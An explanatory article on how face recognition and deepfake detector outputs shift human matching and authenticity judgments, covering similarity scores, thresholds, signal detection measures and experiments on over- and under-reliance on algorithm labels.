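# How algorithm outputs sway human face matching and judgments of media authenticity

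## Face comparison, deepfake detectors and how accuracy is measured

Face matching is the task of deciding whether two images of unfamiliar faces show the same person. Passport officers and police staff do this routinely. Media forensics specialists decide whether a photograph, video or sound recording is authentic or a deepfake, meaning that someone has generated or altered it with AI. In both fields, software can now give an answer before the human does, and researchers have tested how much the software's answer changes the human's. Most of that research concerns faces.

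In a typical case, a passport officer compares a photograph from an application that arrived last week with one from a nine-year-old passport. The jaw and brow look alike. The nose looks broader in the newer picture, though a different lens could explain that, and hair covers the ears in the older one. The officer is undecided, but text below the photographs reads "Computer says: same". If the officer then answers "same", we can't tell from the answer alone whether the faces or the text led to it. In *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, Carragher and Hancock (2022) showed text like this to lay participants, who signed up online and were not selected for experience in comparing faces.

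### From two photographs to a label

Face recognition software works in two settings. In one-to-one matching, it compares a face with a single claimed identity. An electronic passport gate, for example, compares the photograph stored in the passport with a new picture of the traveller, and an officer takes over if the gate finds no match. In a database search, the software compares one image, often a still from a security camera, with thousands or millions on file and returns a candidate list of the most similar faces. British police run more than 25,000 such searches a month on their national database, according to the UK government's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet*. A trained operator reviews the results and passes any match to an investigator.

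The computation is much the same in both settings. The software first finds the face, straightens and crops it, and shrinks it to a small square, only 112 pixels on a side in some systems, according to the US National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024). A neural network then turns the square into a list of numbers, typically 128 to 512, called the template. Developers train the network on photographs of known people until it produces similar templates for pictures of the same person and dissimilar ones for pictures of different people. A short piece of code compares two templates and produces a single number, the similarity score.

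In the system that Carragher and Hancock used as their model, built at the University of Surrey, each template has 512 numbers. One can treat such a list as an arrow in a space of 512 dimensions, and the score is the cosine of the angle between two arrows:

score = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Arrows that point the same way score +1, arrows at right angles score 0 and opposite arrows score −1. A pair that scores at or above the cut-off of +0.40 gets the label "same", and a pair below it gets "different". The officer therefore sees "same" for a pair at 0.41 and for a pair at 0.95, but "different" for a pair at 0.39, even though its score is almost identical to 0.41.

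Other products use different scales. The National Academies list some that run from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100, one that runs to 19,000 and one that runs from 2 to 3. There is no common standard, which is one reason a similarity score can't be read as a probability or a "percentage match", although people still read it that way. In September 2023 a police officer in Reno, Nevada, arrested the wrong man at a casino after its software had flagged him as someone the casino had banned. In the body-camera footage, as reported in Our Town Reno's *City of Reno Now Faces Possible Liability*, the officer concedes that the man might have a double, calls the two "strikingly similar" and then cites a 100% match. Such a figure can mean that the comparison of two templates scored at the top of the product's scale, but it doesn't show how many other people would score as high.

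The cut-off is a choice too. In the description given by NIST, the US standards institute, the owner of the system sets it to carry out a policy. Raising it produces fewer false matches and more missed ones. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) gives a clear picture of the trade. The laboratory, which is the UK's measurement institute, tested a police search algorithm on a database of about 180,000 images:

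| Cut-off | Result |
|---|---|
| 2010 | 5% of searches for people who were not in the database returned somebody |
| 3052 to 3981 | no errors of either kind |
| 7727 | 5% of searches for people who were in the database failed to return them |

The photographs in that test were mostly good, so the same comfortable middle range should not be expected from blurred camera stills. Without that range, someone has to choose which error to tolerate. UK police chiefs raised the cut-off on a search system because it suggested wrong matches more often for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. They reversed the decision a month later, after forces complained of fewer leads, according to Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*.

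Criminal investigations often use no cut-off. The software then returns a fixed number of the most similar faces, even if the person is not in the database, and only the human reviewer can reject them. In a larger image, the reviewer can see details that are lost at 112 pixels, such as pores and small scars. Forensic examiners work from larger images partly because a mole that appears in only one photograph can rule out a match. A low score does not always mean that the photographs show different people, because poor focus also lowers scores.

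### How well people match faces unaided

Most people are good at recognising faces they know, but this skill mostly does not carry over to strangers, although people assume it does. Carragher and Hancock put the usual error rate for matching strangers' faces at about 10–20% for high-quality images and above 30% for images that vary as much as they do in practice, compared with 50% for guessing.

Professionals whose work includes face matching are not reliably better at it than other people. White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers’ Errors in Face Matching*, tested staff at the Sydney passport office during normal working hours. Students came to the officers' desks, where a laptop showed either the student's own photograph or one of the student who looked most like it. The 30 officers wrongly rejected 6% of the valid photographs and wrongly accepted 14% of the fraudulent ones.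 The task was easier than real passport checks because the photographs were only days old and each lookalike came from a pool of 17 students of the same sex, while a real impostor could choose from many more people. On a standard test with 40 pairs of photographs, officers averaged 79.2%, against 81.3% for the general population, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Years of service made no measurable difference either. White and colleagues suggest this is because officers seldom find out whether a decision was right. Accuracy also varied widely between individual officers, from 57% to 95%. A label that is right 90% of the time would therefore be much more accurate than the weakest officers but less accurate than the best.

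### What a media examiner inspects and what a detector returns

An examiner of suspected deepfakes can check the file as well as the picture. Phones, cameras and editing programs each arrange the parts of a file in characteristic ways, so if a video supposedly came straight from a phone but has the layout of an editing program, the discrepancy needs explaining. The metadata may record a date, a device and a location, though anyone can alter these entries and many platforms strip them on upload. In the image itself, the examiner looks for traces of editing, such as a second round of compression or a patch whose grain differs from its surroundings. The examiner also checks whether the shadows fit the same lighting and whether reflections and perspective lines meet where they should. Few of these signs are decisive on their own, since even trimming ten seconds from a genuine video leaves traces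 of editing.

A deepfake detector is usually a neural network that has been trained on authentic and fake examples and returns a single score between 0 and 1. It labels the media "fake" if the score is above a cut-off, often 0.5. If the program displays the score as a percentage, the examiner sees something like "97% fake".

This score would mean a 97% probability that the file is fake only if about 97 of every 100 files with that score were fake, and ordinary training doesn't guarantee that. Training rewards a network for pushing the scores of real and fake examples apart, and on material unlike those examples the scores can stay extreme even when they are wrong. Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian (2026), in *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos*, ran 95 detectors on two collections of 1,000 videos, half of them fake. On average, 28% of judgments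 in one collection and 32% in the other missed the truth by more than 0.7, meaning that an authentic video scored above 0.7 or a fake scored below 0.3. If the scores were probabilities, scores above 0.7 or below 0.3 would be wrong less than 30% of the time, so the overall rate would stay below 30% even for a detector that gave only such scores. Rates this close to 30%, or above it, are hard to reconcile with reading the scores as probabilities.

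A developer can partly fix this by calibrating the detector, which means rescaling its scores to match the share of fakes among test files with each score. The rescaled score still depends on how common fakes were in the test collection. Suppose a detector gives a score of about 0.97 to 60% of fakes and 2% of authentic files. In a test collection with 1,000 of each, 600 fakes and 20 authentic files get that score, so 97% of the files with that score are fake. An insurance company then runs the same detector on 1,000 customer videos, of which 20 are fake. About 12 of the fakes and 20 of the 980 authentic videos get the score. The screen shows "97% fake" for all of these roughly 32 videos, but only about 38% of them are fake.

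The score is also different from the detector's accuracy. An accuracy of 97% means the detector was right about 97% of the files in a whole test, hard and easy together. The same detector can still be very unreliable on the kind of file an examiner has in hand.

### Separating skill from a leaning towards one answer

Percentage correct is a poor measure of people's performance too. If one passport applicant in a hundred is an impostor, an officer who accepts everybody is 99% correct but catches no impostors. Researchers therefore measure both the hit rate, which is the share of same-person pairs that a participant calls "same", and the false alarm rate, which is the share of different-person pairs that the participant calls "same".

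Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception, uses these two rates to measure an observer's skill and their bias towards answering "same" or "different". Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, describe how it applies to faces. Each pair gives the observer an impression of similarity, which is stronger on average for same-person pairs, though the two kinds of pair overlap a good deal. The observer answers "same" whenever the impression exceeds a personal threshold. The software works in broadly the same way, comparing a score with a threshold, but researchers have to infer a person's threshold from their answers.

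In the simplest version, impressions from different-person pairs follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and impressions from same-person pairs follow an identical curve whose mean lies higher by an amount d′. Call the threshold k. Let z be the function that converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Then z(false alarm rate) = −k and z(hit rate) = d′ − k. Subtracting the first from the second removes k:

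d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

This is sensitivity, how well a person tells the two kinds of pair apart, whatever answer they lean towards. A d′ of 0 is guessing. The other quantity is the criterion:

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

c equals k − d′/2, the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between the two curves. When c is 0, the person favors neither answer. A positive c means the person needs more evidence before answering "same", and a negative c means they need less.

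An invented example shows the two coming apart. One person judges 100 same-person pairs and 100 different-person pairs on three occasions:

| | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctant to answer "same" | 69 | 7 | 2.0 | +0.5 | 81% |
| No leaning | 84 | 16 | 2.0 | 0 | 84% |
| Ready to answer "same" | 93 | 31 | 2.0 | −0.5 | 81% |

The person is equally good at telling faces apart in every row, but false alarms rise from 7 in the first row to 31 in the last. That matters a great deal if each false alarm is an impostor with a passport. The percentage correct does not show this change because it is identical in those two rows. Howard and colleagues found this kind of shift in lay participants who saw a "same" or "different" label beside each pair.

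The Sydney officers accepted 94% of valid photographs and 14% of fraudulent ones. By the same formulas, these averages give a d′ of about 2.6 and a c of about −0.2, a slight bias towards acceptance. In a later test, White and colleagues had officers and students compare photographs taken years apart. The two groups together were right on 70.9% of same-person pairs and 89.4% of different-person pairs, which gives a d′ of about 1.8 and a c of about +0.3. Discrimination was worse with the older photographs and the bias changed direction, without any algorithm involved.

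The same calculations apply to deepfakes, with "fake" in place of "same". A hit is a fake that the participant calls fake, a false alarm is an authentic file that the participant calls fake, and c measures how much evidence the participant needs before calling a file fake.

The method has limits. A participant with no false alarms has an infinite z, so researchers either apply a small correction, as Carragher and Hancock did, or pool the answers of many people, as Howard and colleagues did with their 12 pairs per person. If the two bell curves differ in width, d′ depends partly on the threshold. The value of c also drifts on its own during a long session. In Carragher and Hancock's first experiment, it fell from 0.36 in the first half to 0.20 in the second, and it fell about as much among participants who never saw a label as among those who did. Without that comparison group, the experimenters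 could have attributed the whole drift to the algorithm.

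## How a "same" or "different" label shifts a face matching decision

An officer who supervises electronic passport gates can see a gate's decision on a traveller before comparing the faces. The officer is there to catch the gate's mistakes, which is possible only if the gate's decision has little influence on the officer's own comparison. In *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, Fysh and Bindemann (2018) tested whether lay people, students at the University of Kent, could keep their own comparisons separate from such decisions.

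### Students who saw mostly correct labels

Fysh and Bindemann ran three experiments with 30 different students in each. Every student judged 210 pairs of faces, each a student ID photograph and a portrait against a plain white background. A label in the corner of the screen read "same" in green, "different" in red or "unresolved" in yellow. The yellow label represented travellers whom a gate cannot match and an officer must check. In the first two experiments the label was right for 60% of pairs, wrong for 20% and unresolved for 20%. Impostors were rare, as they are at a border. Only 15 of the 210 pairs showed two different people, and only three of those 15 had a wrong label.

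In the first experiment, the researchers explained that most labels were right and some were wrong, and told the students to ignore them all, but the students couldn't fully do so. They judged 81% of same-person pairs correctly when the label was right and 72% when it was wrong. For different-person pairs, the figures were 69% and 61%. Accuracy with "unresolved" labels fell in between, at 76% for same-person pairs and 63% for different-person pairs.

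An officer is not really supposed to ignore the gate, so the second experiment asked students to check each pair carefully before deciding. The labels then had a larger effect. When the label was wrong rather than correct, accuracy fell from 85% to 66% on same-person pairs and from 70% to 48% on different-person pairs. Students therefore accepted about half of the impostors labeled "same". They also overruled 15% of the correct "same" labels and 30% of the correct "different" labels.

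Fysh and Bindemann suspected that seeing wrong labels early on had made the students rely on the labels less, so in the third experiment they removed all wrong labels from the first 140 pairs. They also told students whether each of their first 70 answers was correct. Wrong labels returned in the last 70 pairs, where they lowered accuracy by 25 points on same-person pairs and 39 points on different-person pairs.

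Those two figures are less certain than they look. *Time Pressure and Human-Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (Fysh, 2017), a doctoral thesis that covers the same experiment, reports falls from 94% to 62% and from 70% to 23%, or 32 and 47 points, but its discussion repeats the figures of 25 and 39. Either way, the drops are larger than in the second experiment. But each student saw only one wrongly labelled impostor in the last 70 pairs, so 23% means that seven of the 30 students caught theirs.

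Besides building trust, the feedback probably taught the students that "same" was nearly always the correct answer, because 65 of the first 70 pairs showed the same person. In the last 70 pairs, students caught only 37% of impostors even when the label was "unresolved" and gave no verdict, compared with 69% in the second experiment. Much of the failure to catch impostors therefore came from a general readiness to answer "same", and the wrong label accounts for the further fall from 37% to 23%. The thesis also describes an experiment that removed wrong labels from the first 70 pairs without giving feedback. Wrong labels then lowered accuracy by 20 and 25 points, about as much as when students simply had to check the labels.

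### The same faces under both labels

Fysh and Bindemann's design leaves few different-person pairs to analyse. Howard and colleagues used a more balanced test with 376 volunteers, members of the public in Maryland who had come to try out biometric equipment. The volunteers worked on paper with no time limit. The results were based on six same-person and six different-person pairs, which the researchers had chosen partly because they were hard for a commercial algorithm. The test also included two pairs of celebrity photos, and the researchers excluded 33 people who got these wrong.

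One group saw no labels. A second group read that a computer had already judged each pair, and a third read that a person had. In both of these groups, half the volunteers saw a given pair labeled "same" and half saw it labeled "different". Since both halves judged the same pairs, any difference in their answers had to come from the label or from chance. The even split also meant that the labels were right exactly half the time.

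Volunteers called 72% of same-person pairs "same" when the label agreed and 66% when it said "different". For different-person pairs the rates were 25% and 17%. The formulas for sensitivity and criterion then give:

With the label "same": d′ = 0.583 + 0.674 ≈ 1.26 and c = −½ (0.583 − 0.674) ≈ 0.05

With the label "different": d′ = 0.412 + 0.954 ≈ 1.37 and c = −½ (0.412 − 0.954) ≈ 0.27

Howard and colleagues report nearly the same values, along with a d′ of 1.39 and a c of 0.16 for the group without labels. The two labels thus moved the criterion by about 0.11 each in opposite directions, a difference of 0.22 between them.

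It made no difference whether the label supposedly came from a computer or a person. A "same" label raised the false alarm rate by 8.3 points when it came from a person and by 8.7 points when it came from a computer. What people said about their trust did not reliably show how far they would follow the label. Before the test, 18% of the volunteers in the "person" group said they did not trust other people to identify someone, while only 8% in the "computer" group said this of computers.

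The volunteers answered on a seven-point scale from −3 (certain the people were different) through 0 (not sure) to +3 (certain they were the same). The researchers counted +1 and above as "same". On average, a pair's rating was 0.39 points higher with the label "same" than with "different". However, Howard and colleagues write that labels shifted answers by a full step at the two thresholds on either side of "not sure".

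The two statements are compatible because some steps on the scale cover more evidence than others. "Not sure" covers a narrow range, about as wide as the shift the labels produced, so a pair only just rated "not sure" with the label "different" can be rated "somewhat certain" of a match with the label "same". But someone who is absolutely certain will usually give the same rating under either label. If 39 answers in 100 moved up by one step and the other 61 did not change, the average would rise by 0.39.

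### Distraction from the faces or a moved criterion

There are two main explanations for why labels have this effect. Fysh and Bindemann suggested that students in their third experiment who had come to trust the labels were attending to them instead of the faces. Howard and colleagues argue that people look at the faces as carefully as before but need less evidence to agree with the label than to contradict it.

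If labels distract people, d′ should fall, because a distracted person gets a poorer impression of how similar two faces are. If labels only move the criterion, c should change but d′ should stay the same. Howard and colleagues found no reliable difference in d′ between volunteers with and without labels, and they take this as evidence against distraction.

Fysh's thesis at first seems to contradict this. Students who had to check the labels had a d′ of 1.73 when the labels were right and 0.41 when they were wrong. After the trust-building phase, the values were 1.95 and −0.26. A negative d′ would mean that the students were worse than guessing at telling faces apart, which is hard to believe with ordinary photographs.

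The odd result comes from the way the thesis groups the pairs. The right labels are "same" on same-person pairs and "different" on different-person pairs, so a person who leans towards the label gets more hits and fewer false alarms, which raises d′. With wrong labels, the same leaning lowers d′. Witt, Taylor and colleagues describe this problem in experiments on perception in *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases*. Pairing a cue with the correct category changes d′ even if the cue only changes which answer people favor.

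The remedy is to group the pairs by the word on the label, as Howard and colleagues did. The table does this for all the experiments, using average accuracies and, for the trust-building experiment, those in the thesis:

| Participants | Label | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students who had to ignore the labels | "same" | 81% | 39% | 1.16 | −0.30 |
| | "different" | 72% | 31% | 1.08 | −0.04 |
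| Students who had to check the labels | "same" | 85% | 52% | 0.99 | −0.54 |
| | "different" | 66% | 30% | 0.94 | +0.06 |
| Students after the trust-building phase | "same" | 94% | 77% | 0.82 | −1.15 |
| | "different" | 62% | 30% | 0.83 | +0.11 |
| Maryland volunteers | "same" | 72% | 25% | 1.26 | +0.05 |
| | "different" | 66% | 17% | 1.37 | +0.27 |

Within each experiment, d′ is almost the same under both labels, so the apparent collapse in sensitivity disappears. The criterion shifts by 0.26 among students who had to ignore the labels, by 0.60 among those who had to check them, and by about 1.26 after the trust-building phase. These figures are rough, especially the last, because there were so few different-person pairs. They still fit a shift in criterion much better than a loss of sensitivity that depends on whether the label is accurate.

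Distraction could still play some part. After the trust-building phase, d′ was lower under every label, including "unresolved", where it was about 0.7 compared with 1.1 among the students who had to check. Students who have learned to rely on labels may look less carefully at all the faces, though they may also have been tired by the last 70 pairs. The "unresolved" label is an imperfect comparison because it too is a colored word on the screen.

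Howard and colleagues' results are also consistent with people occasionally copying the label without comparing the faces. Suppose volunteers did this on 7% of pairs and judged the other 93% as the group without labels did, with 70% hits and 19% false alarms. With the label "same", they would have 72% hits (0.07 + 0.93 × 0.70) and 25% false alarms (0.07 + 0.93 × 0.19), which match the observed rates. With "different", they would have 65% and 18%, compared with the observed 66% and 17%. Such copying would lower d′ only to about 1.3, a change well within the experiment's margin of error.

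As a further check, the researchers used the seven-point ratings to estimate how often a same-person pair would get a higher rating than a different-person pair. The labels barely changed this estimate. If participants had often copied the labels with complete confidence, it would have fallen more, but hesitant copying on a few pairs might not have shown up.

Even a change in c alone does not show whether a label altered how the faces looked or how the participant decided. Witt and colleagues demonstrate this with the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrow-like tails make a line look longer or shorter than it is. They simulated observers who had to tell a 5 cm line from a 7 cm line while the tails changed the apparent length of both. The simulated observers never changed their rule for answering "long", yet c changed and d′ did not. In the same way, the label "same" might make two noses look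 more alike, or it might only make the person require less similarity to call the faces a match. Howard and colleagues favor the second explanation and place the effect at a higher level of decision making, but d′ and c cannot distinguish between the two.

### Masked faces and warnings about errors

If people rely on a label when the faces give them little information, covering part of a face should make them rely on it more. *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (Barragan, Howard and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 150 lay participants and a version of the same 12-pair task. For one group, a digital gray mask covered the lower part of one face in each pair.

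Without masks, the criterion differed by 0.21 between the two labels. This is close to the earlier figure of 0.22, although with only 51 people in the group the difference could have been chance. With masks, the difference was 0.45. Participants who saw masked faces mistook two different people for the same person 13% of the time under the label "different" and 33% of the time under "same". They did not seem to notice how much harder the masks made the task. Their accuracy was about 67%, compared with about 80% for people who saw whole faces, but their ratings were on average just as far from "not sure".

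The masked results are a less clear example of a shift in criterion because sensitivity also differed between the labels, at 1.19 under "different" and 0.67 under "same". That gap may be due to chance in a group of 50. Nobody judged masked faces without a label, so there is no baseline for telling whether the labels also reduced these participants' ability to tell the faces apart.

In a second study with 497 people, Barragan and colleagues told some participants that the algorithm was right 65% of the time and others that it was right 95% of the time. Both numbers were invented, and the labels were again right half the time. With masked faces, the difference in criterion was 0.16 for the 65% group and 0.25 for the 95% group, compared with 0.45 in the earlier study. They conclude that reviewers should know that algorithms make errors.

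The advice is sensible, but the evidence for it is indirect. The 0.45 figure comes from an earlier study with different people, and the second study had no group that saw masked faces and labels without an accuracy figure. Only the 65% group differed reliably from the earlier participants. It is also a little strange that people would follow an algorithm less after reading that it is 95% accurate. Barragan and colleagues suggest that people assume near-perfect accuracy unless told otherwise, so even reading "95%" makes them more cautious.

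The warning did not improve accuracy, which stayed between 67% and 70% whichever figure participants had read and whichever label they saw. This is unsurprising because the labels were right half the time, so following them less would avoid some errors but lose about as many correct answers.

### When the shift helps and when it harms

Howard and colleagues' rates show how much depends on the label's accuracy. Suppose half of all pairs show the same person. If every label is right, all the same-person pairs carry the label "same" and people get 72% of them right. All the different-person pairs carry "different", and people get 83% of those right, since they wrongly accept 17%. Overall accuracy is the average, 77.5%. If every label is wrong, the corresponding figures are 66% and 75%, which average 70.5%. For a share p of right labels, the calculation is:

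accuracy = 77.5p + 70.5(1 − p) = 70.5 + 7p

| Share of labels that are right | Accuracy of the people who see them |
|---|---|
| all | 77.5% |
| half | 74% |
| none | 70.5% |

The shift is the same size in every row. It moves people toward the correct answer when the label is right and away from it when the label is wrong, so an experiment with labels that are right half the time will show little change in overall accuracy, however strongly people follow them. Such an experiment alone also can't show whether people were foolish to follow the label or whether the shift counts as anchoring, because both depend on what people had reason to believe about the label.

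Volunteers without labels were right 75% of the time. The formula predicts that volunteers with labels will do better than that once about 64% of the labels are right. This break-even point is very uncertain, because the margin of error on the 75% runs from 73% to 78%. If the true figure were 73%, labels would help even if only about 36% of them were right, and if it were 78%, even perfect labels would not help.

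People who follow the label more closely can gain more accuracy when it is right and lose more when it is wrong. After the trust-building phase in Fysh's thesis, students averaged 82% accuracy across the two kinds of pair when labels were right and 42.5% when they were wrong. Ten more wrong labels per hundred would lower those students' accuracy by about four percentage points, compared with less than one point for the Maryland volunteers.

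Labels can also improve reviewers' average accuracy while making them slightly worse at catching the impostors that the software misses, which is the purpose of human review. Suppose the software labels 950 of 1,000 impostors "different" and the other 50 "same". At Howard and colleagues' rates, reviewers would accept about 162 of the 950 and 12 or 13 of the 50, roughly 174 in all, compared with 190 without labels. But without labels they would accept only nine or ten of the 50 that the software passed.

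### Invented labels and real errors

The example probably overstates how well the reviewers would do, because it treats the software's 50 mistakes as ordinary pairs of faces. In all of these experiments, as Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024) point out in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, the researchers assigned "same" and "different" at random and told participants that the verdicts came from software. Real errors are not random. Carragher and Hancock found that people tend to misjudge the same pairs as the algorithm, so impostors who get past the software are likely to be close lookalikes whom a human would also miss. Barragan and colleagues acknowledge that modern commercial software would have judged every pair they used correctly.

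The labels were also wrong much more often than those of a good modern system. Leaving aside "unresolved" labels, one in four was wrong in Fysh and Bindemann's first two experiments, and one in two was wrong in the Maryland studies. People may well notice these errors. In Barragan and colleagues' second study, 69% of those who saw labels said beforehand that they would trust an algorithm to identify someone. Afterwards, 53% of the 95% group and 45% of the 65% group said so, although nobody had told them which answers were correct. Labels that are nearly always right might therefore have more influence than these did, and later experiments have used more realistic accuracy rates.

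Howard and colleagues' comparison group consisted of different people, and Fysh and Bindemann's students saw each pair only once, with a label already beside it. When someone agreed with a wrong label, neither study could show whether the label had changed their mind or they would have made the same mistake alone. It is also unclear whether people who are worse at matching faces follow labels more, because neither team measured this ability separately, as *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* notes. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) dealt with the first problem in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* by asking participants to judge each pair both before and after seeing the label.

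## When people follow the algorithm and when they overrule it

Comparing people's answers before and after they see an algorithm's label reveals two kinds of mistake. Researchers call it over-reliance when someone accepts a wrong label and gives up a correct answer, and under-reliance when someone rejects a correct label and keeps a wrong answer.

In a study by Hua and colleagues, 129 lay participants made 10,062 judgments of face pairs with the help of an algorithm's label, which was wrong in 774 of them. Participants switched from a wrong answer to the label's correct one 1,513 times, and from a correct answer to the label's wrong one 138 times. About 2,120 final answers were wrong. At most 774 of those can have come from accepting a wrong label, so participants rejected a correct label in at least roughly 1,350 cases.

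The same person can accept a wrong label from the algorithm and reject a correct one in a single session. In an experiment with 160 lay participants in the United States, 37 people judged 38 of 40 labeled face pairs correctly, the same score as the software. Eight of them followed every label, including the two wrong ones. Another eight corrected both wrong labels but rejected two correct ones. The remaining 21 must have accepted one wrong label and rejected one correct label, since that is the only other way to make two errors.

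### Five experiments with labels of known accuracy

Mueller and colleagues write that a person and an algorithm together can beat the algorithm alone if the person corrects its errors and defers to it when their own answer is wrong. Carragher and Hancock ran five experiments to test whether lay participants manage this, and registered their predictions and analyses before collecting data. Participants judged 84 pairs of faces alone, then another 84 with a label below the photographs. Half of the pairs showed the same person. A comparison group saw the word "offline" instead of the label.

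The labels came from the University of Surrey's network, which had judged all 168 pairs correctly. The researchers created errors, usually by reversing the network's labels on the pairs whose scores were closest to the cut-off. They asked participants to correct the computer whenever they thought it was wrong, and in four of the experiments told participants exactly how accurate it was.

| What participants saw | Accuracy of the labels | People alone | People with labels |
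|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 97.6% | 75.5% | 83.5% |
| Label and score | 97.6% | 76.2% | 86.6% |
| Label, accuracy stated | 92.9% | 76.6% | 84.0% |
| Label, accuracy stated | 54.8% | 73.9% | 73.6% |
| Label, accuracy not stated | 92.9% | 74.3% | 81.2% |
| Label, accuracy not stated | 54.8% | 76.0% | 75.0% |
| Label, wrong on easy pairs | 90.5% | 75.3% | 82.9% |
| Label, wrong on hard pairs | 90.5% | 76.5% | 83.1% |

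The accurate labels helped in every experiment, while the comparison groups hardly changed. But people who saw accurate labels were never as accurate as the labels themselves. In the first experiment, participants knew that 97.6% of the labels were right and could have matched that figure by copying every one. They still made about 14 errors in 84 pairs. Only two labels were wrong, so at least 12 of those errors came from rejecting correct labels.

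Adding a score to the label made no reliable difference. Participants saw text such as "0.75 (same)" and knew that the cut-off was 0.50. The two wrong labels had the scores nearest the cut-off, 0.45 and 0.55, so participants could have used the scores as a clue to which labels to doubt.

*Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed the data from all five experiments. It compared the participants with statistical models, ranging from very efficient to very inefficient, of how a person might combine their own judgment with an algorithm's. The participants came closest to the least efficient models.

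They also missed the software's errors. On the pairs that the software got wrong in the first experiment, accuracy was about 15 points lower with the label than without it when the photographs showed different people, and 5 points lower when they showed the same person. After adjusting for small changes in the comparison group's accuracy on these pairs, the falls were about 12 and 10 points. These figures come from only two pairs of each kind, and accuracy rose slightly on one of the same-person pairs.

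### A poor algorithm that did no visible harm

Algorithm labels that were right on only 54.8% of pairs did not measurably lower participants' average accuracy, even when participants were told only that the computer would be right on "most" pairs. Carragher and Hancock suggest that people can judge to some degree how accurate an algorithm is as they work with it.

The result is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because, as the calculation for the Maryland volunteers showed, following labels barely changes average accuracy when about half of them are wrong. Imagine a person with a d′ of 1.6 and no leaning towards either answer, who is right on 78.8% of pairs without labels. Suppose every label moves this person's criterion by 0.36 in its own direction. They are then right on 87.7% of correctly labeled pairs and 67.0% of wrongly labeled ones. Their overall accuracy depends on the mix:

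With 92.9% of labels right: 0.929 × 87.7 + 0.071 × 67.0 ≈ 86.2%

With 54.8% of labels right: 0.548 × 87.7 + 0.452 × 67.0 ≈ 78.3%

The good algorithm raises this person's accuracy by 7.4 points, the same gain Carragher and Hancock observed when they stated the algorithm's accuracy. The poor one lowers it by half a point, too little for the experiment to detect. People who followed both algorithms equally readily would therefore have produced about the same averages as those observed. The same shift also implies that accuracy falls by about 12 points on wrongly labeled pairs, close to the falls in the first experiment.

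The experiment is evidence against blind copying. To gain 7.4 points that way, participants would have had to copy about 45% of the good algorithm's labels without looking at the faces. If they had copied the poor algorithm as often, they would have lost nearly nine points.

### Errors that most people would have caught alone

In the last of the five experiments, Carragher and Hancock chose which pairs of faces would get wrong labels based on how hard people found them. One group saw wrong labels on eight easy pairs, which 89% to 99% of earlier participants had judged correctly without help. Another group saw them on eight hard pairs, which 22% to 70% had judged correctly. The researchers expected the first group to do better than the algorithm by overruling its obvious mistakes and following its other labels. Anyone who did this consistently would have been right on nearly every pair.

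The group averaged 82.9%, while the labels alone were 90.5% accurate. Its gain did not differ reliably from that of the group with hard errors. When the label was wrong, accuracy fell even on the easy pairs, though less than on the hard ones. In the comparison group, accuracy changed by less than three points on either kind of pair.

The researchers may have lost some of the most sceptical participants. They excluded 18 of the 56 people who saw the easy errors, compared with 8 of the 55 who saw the hard ones. One reason for excluding people was that they wrongly answered a question about the experimental condition, which could include the algorithm's stated accuracy. People who noticed blatant mistakes might well have remembered the algorithm as worse than it was.

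### Stated accuracy and trust

Carragher and Hancock found no reliable difference between people who knew the algorithm's accuracy and people who did not. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, tested this more directly with 94 lay participants from German universities. The same software, which was right on about 93% of face pairs, was described at different times as having an accuracy of 95%, 70% or "unknown". Participants were about equally accurate under all three descriptions, whether the label was right or wrong.

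People's existing trust seems to matter more. Hua and colleagues note that people with more trust in automation, relative to their confidence in themselves, do better with an algorithm's help. In the experiment with 160 participants, 130 said, after seeing three example labels, one of them wrong, that they trusted the software to help, and 30 said that they did not. The median gain in accuracy was 10 points among those who trusted it and 6.25 among those who did not. But on the two pairs that the software got wrong, those who trusted it were right on 1.06 on average, and the others on 1.33. Without labels, both groups had been right on about 1.55 of two similar pairs.

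The difference on wrong labels was only just statistically significant. The researchers measured participants' trust rather than assigning it, so some other trait could explain the pattern. Participants also seemed to expect to overrule the software when it was right. They knew it was right 95% of the time, yet on average they predicted they would reach only 81.5% accuracy with its help.

### Difficult faces and changing software

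Estévez-Almenzar, Baeza-Yates and Castillo (2025), in *Human Response to Decision Support in Face Matching*, varied both the difficulty of the faces and the accuracy of the software. The hard pairs had left people unsure in an earlier test. The researchers reversed the software's scores to produce errors. Each of the 320 lay participants judged 30 pairs, 24 of which showed the same person. Most participants answered first, then saw the software's suggestion with its score and could change their answer.

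| Share of suggestions that were right | Normal pairs, before and after | Hard pairs, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 71% → 80% | 58% → 65% |
| 50% | 69% → 66% | 55% → 56% |
| 5% | 64% → 61% | 54% → 38% |

Software that was wrong on 95% of pairs did little damage when the pairs were normal. On hard pairs it lowered accuracy by 16 points, more than twice what the accurate software added. The loss was larger than the gain partly because the inaccurate software contradicted people more often, which gave it more chances to change their answers. A person who realised how often it was wrong could have been right on 95% of pairs by always answering the opposite. After the test, participants with normal pairs rated the accurate software as more useful, but those with hard pairs rated the two almost equally.

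Other groups worked with software whose accuracy changed after every ten pairs. When it fell from 95% to 50% and then to 5%, people judging normal pairs became four points less accurate if nobody told them about the changes. They became one point less accurate if a message told them each time that a different machine would now make the suggestions, but not whether it was better or worse. When the software improved from 5% to 95%, people's accuracy barely changed.

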